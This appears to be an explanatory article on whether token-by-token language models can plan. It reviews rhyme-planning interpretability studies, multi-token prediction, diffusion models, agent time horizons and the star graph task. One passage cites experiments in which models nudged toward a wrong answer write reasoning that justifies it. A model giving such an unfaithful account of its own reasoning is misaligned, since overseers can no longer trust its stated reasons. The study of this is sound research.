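# Multi-token prediction, text diffusion and planning in language models

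## What is the token-by-token obstacle to planning?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and most language models in use today write one token at a time. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A left-to-right (or "autoregressive") model computes each new token from the tokens before it. Some researchers hold that such a model cannot plan, because planning requires deciding on the end before writing the beginning, and a left-to-right model writes the beginning first.

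The token-by-token obstacle is the claim that writing one token at a time, with each computed from the text so far, prevents a model from keeping to a plan. Some arguments about the safety of language models assume this claim is true. It needs a precise definition because developers now also train models to predict several tokens at once, and build models that draft and revise a whole block of text together.

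### How a left-to-right model writes

In each run, called a forward pass, the model turns every token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text, and the next forward pass uses the longer text.

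Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "She ate", 30% of texts continue with "an apple", 10% with "an orange" and 60% with "a pear". A perfect left-to-right model gives "an" a probability of 0.4, then gives "apple" a probability of 0.75 after "an". The product is 0.3, so predicting the phrase one word at a time doesn't change its probability. The 0.4 for "an" already depends on which fruits are likely to follow.

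The same holds for any text. For every distribution over sequences, including the distribution of texts that careful planners write, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this argument the chain-rule defence. So the formula doesn't rule out any plan, but a real model may be unable to compute the required probabilities. A forward pass does a fixed amount of work per token, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a proof that some next-token probabilities need computing resources that grow faster than any polynomial.

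### How it learns

In the first and longest stage of training, pre-training, the model learns from existing text by minimising the next-token loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is small when the model gave the true token a high probability. In the fruit example, the terms are 0.92 for "an" and 0.29 for "apple" (with natural logarithms), so the loss for the whole phrase is about 1.20.

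This training, called teacher forcing, always gives the model the correct earlier tokens. If the model would have put "a" after "She ate", the training procedure still scores its next prediction as the continuation of "She ate an". Teacher forcing is efficient because one forward pass over a complete text scores every position at once, and Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, credits this parallel training with making the approach so scalable. When the trained model writes, it has to continue from its own output instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing training from generation, since a model can fail to learn a plan or fail to write out one it has learned.

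### What the model keeps between tokens

Running the whole text through the model again for every new token would waste a lot of work. In each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every position. Attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones by matching against the keys and taking a weighted mix of the values. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Raschka's tutorial on coding a cache uses the phrase "Time flies fast" as an example. Without the cache, the program recomputes "Time" and "flies" at every step instead of computing only the newest token.

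For fixed weights, the tokens determine the contents of a model's cache, so the cache isn't a hidden memory where the model could keep a plan apart from what it has written. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the cache as an exact internal state that each incoming token updates. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states as a lemma that the same model on the same tokens produces the same cache, so any randomness in the cache comes from the tokens. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. When they removed the cache and recomputed everything from the text, each model produced the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding as it had with the cache. These are small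 models and short outputs, but the result follows from the architecture, so size shouldn't change it.

The cache can still hold work done in advance. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) built an artificial task to show this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The model reads a stream of random numbers. At some positions it must output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the ten previous numbers, and at the rest it repeats the current number. The sine of the current number can help only at later positions, but a two-layer model learned to compute it immediately and store it for those positions to read. When one position in ten required the sum, the model's error was 0.016. When the researchers stopped later positions from influencing how earlier ones learned, the error was 0.97, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

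So a left-to-right model can prepare for tokens it has not yet written, and anyone with the weights and the text could reproduce that preparation exactly.

### Three claims inside the obstacle

Papers often state the obstacle loosely. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), which presents a diffusion model for code, says that token-by-token generation "lacks a mechanism for global planning". Bachmann and Nagarajan report a growing belief that a next-token predictor is merely an "impressive improv artist". *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a failed attempt to detect machine writing by assuming that models write without foresight. The method compared how likely each word is given only the text before it with how likely it is given the text on both sides. The failure is only weak evidence against the assumption, because a detector can fail for many reasons.

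At least three claims are in play, and each could be true while the others are false.

**The training claim** is that training rewards only the next token, so a model never learns to prepare for later ones. Each term of the loss scores a single token, and Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* that teacher forcing "latches on local patterns" and neglects the hard decisions. But taken literally, the claim is false. The loss at a later token depends, through attention, on what the model computed at earlier positions, so correcting a late mistake also adjusts the early computation. Wu and colleagues' sine experiment relies on this. This does not rule out a weaker version of the claim, that seeing the correct earlier tokens may let a model fit the later ones by a shortcut, without learning to look ahead. Bachmann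 and Nagarajan argue that this happens in some tasks.

The claim also covers only part of a model's training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes next-token loss as the objective of pre-training, which is followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer as a whole.

**The revision claim** is that a model cannot take back a token once written. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each token as "irrevocably appended to the prefix", where it influences every later token. The best-known argument from this premise is that errors compound. If each token has a chance ε of being wrong, a response of L tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)^L. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that when ε is 0.01, the chance of at least one error reaches 0.86 by the 200th token.

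*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, traces the most-cited version of the error-compounding argument to a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The post accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that recovery is impossible. Both assumptions look doubtful for ordinary writing. A model that cannot erase a sentence can still write "that was wrong" and carry on from there, and a surrounding program can check the output and return to an earlier point. The formula also counts any departure from one correct response as an error, although most questions have many acceptable answers. The claim that a model cannot revise its output is therefore true of tokens, but extending it to answers requires further assumptions. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the difficulty of revisiting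 earlier predictions among the limits of left-to-right writing, but adds that left-to-right models have still achieved state-of-the-art results.

**The recovery claim** is that a plan survives from one token to the next only if the model can recover it from the text so far. This follows almost directly from the fact that the cache is computed from that text. A human reader need not be able to recover the plan. For example, a model given the first page of a mystery might compute that the butler did it, even if no sentence on the page mentions the butler. It can compute the same thing again at every later token, as long as the added text doesn't push it towards another culprit. But it can't privately choose at random between the butler and the gardener and remember the choice, because chance enters only when the software samples a token, which then becomes part of the text.

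*Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every production model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a model loses any plan that it can recover only from text beyond that limit.

### Lookahead, persistence and goal pursuit

People use the word "planning" for at least three abilities. Lookahead means using information about later parts of an output to choose an earlier part, as when a model writes "an" because the next word will be "apple". Persistence means that a plan formed in one output still guides the next, perhaps after a user's reply or a search result. Goal pursuit means choosing actions over many steps to reach one outcome, and adjusting when something goes wrong.

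A model that can plan ahead within one output won't necessarily keep its plan for the next. The text and the activations computed from it remain available throughout an output, but some of them may be lost between outputs. Hangman can test this, because the host picks a secret word and must answer guesses about its letters consistently. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four models act as host and deleted the models' private reasoning after each turn, as standard chat interfaces do. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the board. The candidates included the host's own word. A consistent host would confirm that word and reject the rest. The hosts did this in 2% to 12% of games, depending on the model.

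The same models scored 82% to 98% when they kept their private reasoning from turn to turn. Baldelli and colleagues also ran a version in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The gains there were less even. Scores rose from 2–26% to 16–82%, but one model barely improved, so keeping the reasoning is evidently not always enough. Still, the reasoning was text, and restoring it restored much of the plan, as the recovery claim predicts.

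Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent seeing only the public conversation cannot both leave several secrets possible and stay faithful to one of them. The proof requires that the secret can differ between two identical conversations. It doesn't cover a model that always settles on "jazz" after the same opening, because that model could work out "jazz" again at each turn. The result therefore limits free private choices, but not plans that follow from the situation.

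Pursuing a goal also requires noticing when a step fails and adjusting. *ALPINE* (2024) describes planning as selecting successive steps to reach a desired goal, and studies it through path-finding, in which the model is given a network, a start and a target and writes a route. This tests the choice of steps, but a correct route through a fixed network can't fail partway, so success shows little about whether a model would notice a failure and adjust. LeCun's notion of planning depends on this missing part. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he tied planning to a model of the world that predicts the results of an action, and he regards language models as essentially a dead end. He could be right that they are a dead end even if they looked ahead perfectly within a paragraph.

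Conversely, an agent could pursue a goal for a long time with very little lookahead inside any single output if it wrote its plan into a file, read the file before each step and checked the result. Proving or refuting the token-by-token obstacle for one output would therefore not settle what such an agent can do.

### Two departures from token-by-token writing

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next several tokens from the same position, using extra output layers called prediction heads. In the basic version that Gloeckle and colleagues describe, the extra heads are used only during training, and the model still writes one token at a time. The method appears to count against the training claim, but the basic version does not affect the revision and recovery claims.

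A text diffusion model starts from masked or random tokens and turns them into text over several passes, called denoising steps, which refine a whole block of positions together. Google has built at least two, Gemini Diffusion and the open DiffusionGemma. According to Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production*, DiffusionGemma runs up to four times faster than the left-to-right model it derives from, with some loss of quality. Diffusion appears to undermine the revision claim most directly, at least in designs that let a guess change before the block is final. Diffusion models are not trained simply to predict the next token, so the training claim does not apply to them without changes. It is harder to tell whether the recovery claim applies, because that depends on whether a design passes anything except finished text from one block to the next.

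## How much do left-to-right models already plan?

The chain-rule defence leaves all the difficulty inside the individual probabilities. The exact probability of the next token is a sum over every way the text could continue:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T} p(x_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid x_{<t})$$

When a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the correct probability of the first word depends on every line that begins with that word and ends in a rhyme. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and eight more tokens to write, computing it exactly would mean summing over 10⁴⁰ possible continuations. The model has only one forward pass of fixed size, so it can only approximate this sum. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that a model of a given size can approximate it well, or that training will find weights that do so.

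Some critics think left-to-right models can't plan because they spend constant time on each token. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote an argument that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They agree that this applies to planning inside the model, but reply that a simpler, heuristic kind of planning could still be possible. People are poor planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak. The objection is strongest for problems that need a long search, which finding a rhyme usually doesn't. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a given model plans.

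### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The fruit example is a reason to expect some lookahead, because a model needs some idea of the next word to predict "an" well. In the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic researcher makes the same point about a model that answers "An astronomer".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for showing that a model plans. The first, forward planning, is that something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to write it. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which amounts to lookahead. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation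 may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without lookahead.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was the first to offer causal evidence of both. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary network to separate the model's activations into features, components that each respond to roughly one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit".

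Next they changed those features and let the model write again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a" also disappeared, so the planned word had been influencing the middle of the line. When they injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a line that ended in "green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They varied the position of the intervention in one couplet, and it worked only at the line break.

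They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Three groups have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, and they disagree about how common it is.

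Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected two sets of first lines, one ending in a rhyme such as "-ight" and the other in a different rhyme, then averaged each model's activations at the end of the lines in each set. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector. Adding it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

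To test for lookahead, they then removed the last word of each second line, deleted the first line of the couplet, and had the model fill the gap. With no rhyme left to match, the model should favour the original rhyme only if the remaining words lead towards it. All 23 models favoured the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after steering towards "-ight". The group concludes that this kind of planning is universal and starts at about a billion parameters.

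Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in the open Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though they did see lookahead on short-range tasks. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of such "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

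Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the middle of the second line, but a steered model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original wording as from the new wording. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model wrote most of the line with little planning, then attended back to the first line near the end to retrieve the rhyme.

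These results conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and tested whether the wording favoured the rhyme more than chance, so even a slight tendency would count. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they compared the two wordings, and strong steering could hide a slight tendency. Their method also missed a fair number of rhyme features. It is plausible that many models lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write but few build the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features in the larger models that set up short phrases such as "in the night".

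To find where the rhyme information sits, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes predicted the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, an average of eight tokens earlier. They did far better on couplets than on ordinary text, where probes at that distance did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The signal at the line break grew with model size.

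They next replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%), though the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the same swap had almost no effect. Those models kept getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and didn't use the information that a probe could read from their line-break activations.

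This is a good reason to distrust claims of planning that rest on probes alone. It doesn't show that Qwen and Llama never look ahead, because a model can attend to "fright" again at each token and still produce words that lead to "night". But because "fright" is already in the text, attending to it shows that the model has found the rhyme constraint, not whether it has also selected a word to end on.

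### Why next-token training produces any lookahead

Wu and colleagues, whose sine experiment showed that a model can do computation in advance for later tokens, proposed two explanations for lookahead in ordinary text. In pre-caching, a model computes something useless for predicting the current token because it will help predict later ones. In breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the current token happens to help with later ones too, without any special preparation.

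Wu and colleagues separated the two with myopic training, the same restriction on learning that they used in the sine experiment. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training does not reward it for preparing them for later tokens. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, both ways. The normal version reached a loss of 3.28 per token and the myopic version 3.40. The 0.12 gap means the myopic model gave the true token a probability about 11% lower on (geometric) average. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which means that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does.

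In a repeat of the comparison on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. Those models are small by current standards, and the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation to help. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much pre-caching a frontier model does.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another reason a model may represent features that don't help it predict the next token. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns for positions where it is useful will also appear at positions where it isn't. The researchers call this circuit sharing. They measured it in a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are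 legal next, yet training still led the model to represent them, though more weakly than the other squares. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to representing these squares. The direct reward for predicting the next move made no clear contribution, pre-caching made a small one, and circuit sharing probably made the largest.

Next-token training allows lookahead but can encourage it only weakly, and on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graph task it fails to produce lookahead at all. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing is partly responsible, because a model that predicts the wrong article ("a" or "an") in training still continues from the correct one. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from the article it chose. They expect this to encourage planning more strongly, but they didn't test it. Maar and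 colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on their planning measures than the same models before tuning, which is consistent with this suggestion but doesn't isolate the cause.

### How far ahead, and along how many routes?

Rhymes come at a known place, which makes them convenient to study but unusual. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure lookahead without choosing a target word in advance. They trained small models on several tasks and used a second network to compress all the activations over a prompt into a single code. They compressed the model's final activation at each later token in the same way, and then computed the mutual information between the two codes:

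$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = H(Z_A) - H(Z_A \mid Z_B)$$

Here H(Z_A) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the first code, and H(Z_A | Z_B) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the second. The mutual information is zero when knowing one code doesn't help you predict the other. If it stays high for tokens far beyond the prompt, the activations over the prompt already contain information about what the model will do at those tokens.

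How far ahead this information extended depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine each other, it had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens further on. It persisted in path-finding, where the prompt lists the connections in a network and the model writes a route between a fixed start and a fixed goal. On routes of four nodes, the prompt activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first.

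Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. They also mention a more mundane possible explanation, that the node beside the goal is less uncertain. The goal is the same in every problem, so a model could simply look up its neighbours.

They also tested whether the model represents routes it doesn't take, which they call branch awareness. Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. With next-token training, on problems the model solved, the prompt activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy when routes had four nodes, but only 1.45 times as much when they had six. Accuracy fell from 92% on the four-node routes to 60% on the six-node routes.

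Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they draw conclusions only from comparisons within a task. They also didn't change the activations to see whether the output would change. This matters because Ma and Rui found rhyme signals that went unused. Information about the unused route might likewise be present in the model without affecting its output.

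### Plans that the model writes down

The findings above concern planning inside the model's activations, and the well-supported cases span a phrase or a line. A model can plan much further ahead by writing the plan into its output. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning and call planning inside the activations implicit.

Suppose a model writes the plan "find the failing test, fix the parser, then run everything again". Every later forward pass can attend to those words while they remain in the model's context window. After fixing the parser, the model only needs to find its place in the list instead of working out the whole task again.

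Writing out intermediate steps also lets a model get around the fixed amount of computation per token. To multiply 37 by 48, a model can write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and that 37 × 8 is 296, and then add the two to get 1,776. Each step takes few operations and can use results already in the text. The constant-time objection applies to what a model can compute before its next token, but the total computation grows with every token it writes.

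The plan a model writes out isn't always the one that determines its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They argue that the answer must already have been shaping the reasoning, which would be implicit lookahead across a whole chain of thought, a much longer span than a line of verse. However, the nudge stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could use it at every token without carrying a hidden plan forward.

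### How long a task can an agent finish?

Written plans matter most for agents, which are models run inside a program (a scaffold) that lets them use tools and feeds the results back. METR, which evaluates agents, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

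Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The 50% horizon is the length at which a = b log t. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it doesn't consider them robust.

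Sixteen hours is two working days for the human expert, and the agent may take far less time. An agent that finishes half of such tasks must do much of what pursuing a goal requires, including noticing failures and trying something else. We can't tell from the measurement how much of this depends on lookahead inside the model and how much on written notes, error messages and repeated attempts. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the architecture of Claude Mythos Preview, so although it probably writes left to right, as most language models do, the result doesn't prove what a left-to-right model can achieve.

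### Do errors compound?

The error-compounding argument associated with LeCun implies that long outputs should almost always fail. If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without one is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 20,000. The arithmetic is right, but changing either of the argument's two assumptions, that errors are independent and that they are beyond repair, changes the answer enormously.

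Errors may not be independent across tokens, because they can be concentrated in the tasks that the model finds hard. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine out of ten tasks but errs on 1% of tokens in the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.1% per token, yet 90% of its outputs are free of errors.

Now suppose errors are independent again, but the model can repair them. At each token a sound piece of work goes wrong with probability ε, and a faulty one gets fixed with probability r. The chance that the work is sound after L tokens is

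$$P_L = \frac{r}{r + \varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{r + \varepsilon}(1 - r - \varepsilon)^L$$

When r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If ε is 0.001 and r is 0.01, a repair takes about 100 tokens on average, and the work is sound about 91% of the time, no matter how long the output gets. That percentage depends on how quickly the model repairs errors relative to how often it makes them.

Real agents don't have constant rates of error or repair, so the 91% is only an illustration. But without repair, the formula implies a rate of fatal errors that looks implausibly low. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task that takes it 100,000 tokens could make no more than about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. Either fatal errors are extremely rare, or agents recover from many of their mistakes. We can't tell which from a time horizon, though agents that run tests and read error messages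 have an obvious way to recover.

The argument still holds for mistakes that can't be repaired. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends a message to the wrong person, r is zero for that mistake, and the chance of avoiding all such mistakes shrinks with each risky step.

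## When does next-token training fail to teach lookahead?

The error-compounding argument is about the errors a model makes when it writes, and it assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan questioned that assumption. They designed a task that a person can do in seconds and trained several models on 200,000 examples of it, but the models did no better than chance.

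### The star graph task

A star graph has several arms of equal length leading away from one start node. The prompt lists the connections (edges) in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write the path from the start to the goal. Every example has new random node numbers, so the model can't memorise routes and has to learn a general method.

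Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the edges in a random order instead of grouped by arm. For example, the input might be 2→7, 9→1, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 5→10, 8→2 and 4→9, followed by a request for the path from 4 to 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

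The model can copy the 4 from the prompt. The next token is the only hard one. It could be 8, 9 or 5, and no single edge shows which is right. The model has to start at the goal and work backwards: 2 leads to 7, 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8. So it needs the whole path before it can write the 8. After that, it can follow the only edge out of 8, which goes to 2, and the only edge out of 2, which goes to 7.

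### How the shortcut takes over

Under teacher forcing, a model learning to predict the 2 already sees "4, 8", so it only has to find the edge that begins with 8 and copy the node at the other end. It can predict the 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

The rule is easy, so the model learns it early, and the loss on the 2 and the 7 falls to almost zero. Together with the 8, those two tokens give the path the model has to find, so they could have helped it learn the backward search, but with so little loss they now provide almost no training signal. A model that follows edges and guesses evenly among the three arms has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first choice and roughly zero on the other tokens.

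To get below 1.10, the model has to learn the backward search from the first choice alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard because the search chains several operations together, and one wrong operation makes the final node wrong. A model that has most of the chain right gets about the same loss as one that has none of it right, so training can't steer it towards the answer. If there are *C* candidate operations for each of *l* steps, the model faces

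$$C^{\,l}$$

combinations. Ten candidates and four steps make 10,000 combinations, of which one works. Their proof depends on assumptions that can fail. In this task, for instance, the correct operation is the same at every step, so a model that was inclined to repeat itself would have only ten candidates to try.

They checked the explanation by inserting a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step of the answer. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models continued to the end of that arm at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Without this inserted step, the models picked an arm at random. With two arms, accuracy was between 48% and 50% for all three models tested: a small transformer, the larger pre-trained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-arm experiment in *How Transformers Learn to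 Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* and also got 50% with every amount of training data they tried.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from compounding errors, because the mistake comes at the first step and doesn't build up. They also say that no surrounding program can repair it. That seems too strong for this task, since a program could check whether the path ends at the goal and ask the model again if it doesn't. With three arms, this would take three attempts on average. But ten such choices in a row would take about 59,000, so guessing and checking is a poor substitute for lookahead.

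### What happens without the shortcut

If the shortcut uses up the training signal, removing it should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried this in two ways.

In teacherless training, they replaced the earlier answer tokens in the model's input with copies of a meaningless dummy token. Writing *g* for the prompt, *r* for the answer nodes and *m* for the dummy, the loss changes from

$$-\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid g, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}) \quad \text{to} \quad -\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid g, m, \dots, m)$$

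The model still has to produce 4, 8, 2, 7, but it can't see the 8 when it predicts the 2. The easiest way to find the 2 is now to look for the node that leads to the goal. The model can then look for the node that leads to 2. Accuracy during training fits this account, because it improves first on the later nodes in the path.

The other method kept teacher forcing and reversed the answer, so the model wrote 7, 2, 8, 4. Only one edge leads into each node along the way, so the model just follows an edge at every step and faces no difficult first choice.

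As a control, they also trained GPT-2 to predict only the first node after the start, where the shortcut cannot help. These are the percentages GPT-2 got right. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
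| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The first choice is hard to learn by itself, and the control shows that the shortcut doesn't interfere with it directly. Instead, the shortcut removes the training signal from the other nodes that could have helped the model learn it.

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely, and in most of the failures the model couldn't fit its training examples. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. But where GPT-2 succeeded, it must have computed the path internally before it produced the first node, which requires substantial lookahead. So the same architecture that performed at chance under standard training was capable of the search.

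### Can standard training succeed?

Frydenlund's 2024 paper proves that a left-to-right transformer can solve the task. The proof is a program in RASP, a language made up of operations that a transformer layer can perform. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. None of the left-to-right models in the paper learned the task with shuffled edges. The closest success came from a model that generated its answer left to right but read the prompt in both directions. Up to 45% of that model's training runs succeeded when the training data included the same graph with different goals.

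Reading order is part of the difficulty. A left-to-right model reads 9→1 before 4→9, so when it processes 9→1 it can't yet use the fact that 9 is next to the start. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that models could learn the task if the edges of each arm stayed in order, even with the arms mixed together.

In 2025, standard training with fully shuffled edges still failed on the smallest, nine-node graph after 100 million examples. But several small changes made the task learnable. One was hiding some of the earlier answer nodes during training. If the 8 is hidden, the model has to find the 2 by taking one step back from 7, which is the first step of the full search. Another was having the prompt name a random node on the correct arm, instead of always the last one. Varying the length of the arms also worked, as did training on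 a kind of branching tree and testing on stars.

Frydenlund argues that these changes all work by giving the model shorter versions of the search, from which it can build up to the full one. A change doesn't have to block the shortcut to work. When only the arm lengths vary, the model learns to choose the right arm even though teacher forcing still reveals the previous node and the edge-following rule still works.

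An experiment by Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. They used binary trees, where the path branches at every node before the goal, so the partial answer never determines the next node. Models trained on next-token prediction learned this task, and accuracy rose with more data and larger models, though multi-token prediction did better in most settings. A tree removes the shortcut, but it also contains easier choices close to the goal, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

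All of Frydenlund's fixes became less reliable as the arms grew in length or number. They show that next-token training can teach this kind of search, but they don't make the training efficient.

### Training on the graph description

The experiments so far scored the model only on the answer. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* that this choice makes a large difference, even though the random numbers in the prompt can't be predicted.

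They trained left-to-right transformers on up to 50 million examples, each used only once. For one version they computed the loss only on the path, and for the other on every token, including the list of edges, the start and the goal. The version trained on every token reached at least 95% accuracy on most of the graphs they tried, while the version trained only on the path failed to learn the task. Both used ordinary teacher forcing and the same number of examples.

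Trainin and colleagues don't know exactly why this works. They suggest that the model has to represent the graph's structure to predict its description. That is plausible, because the description isn't completely random. For example, the goal is always the end of an arm, so a model that can identify the ends of arms will predict the goal better. Predicting the prompt would then give the model practice at connecting edges, which the edge-following shortcut doesn't.

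The result affects how far the original failure can be generalised, because pre-training puts a loss on every token of a text and so more closely resembles the version that succeeded.

However, fifty million examples is 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, and it still wasn't enough for some of the graphs. The number of examples needed rose steeply with graph size, much faster than for a diffusion model trained on the same task. Larger left-to-right models needed fewer examples. In smaller and larger models alike, accuracy jumped early, stayed flat for a long time, then jumped again. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as learning to follow single edges and the second as learning to combine them into a search. If they are right, the shortcut may be a stage on the way to the solution, and a model whose training stopped during the plateau would look as if it could never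 learn the task.

### Does the failure extend to other tasks?

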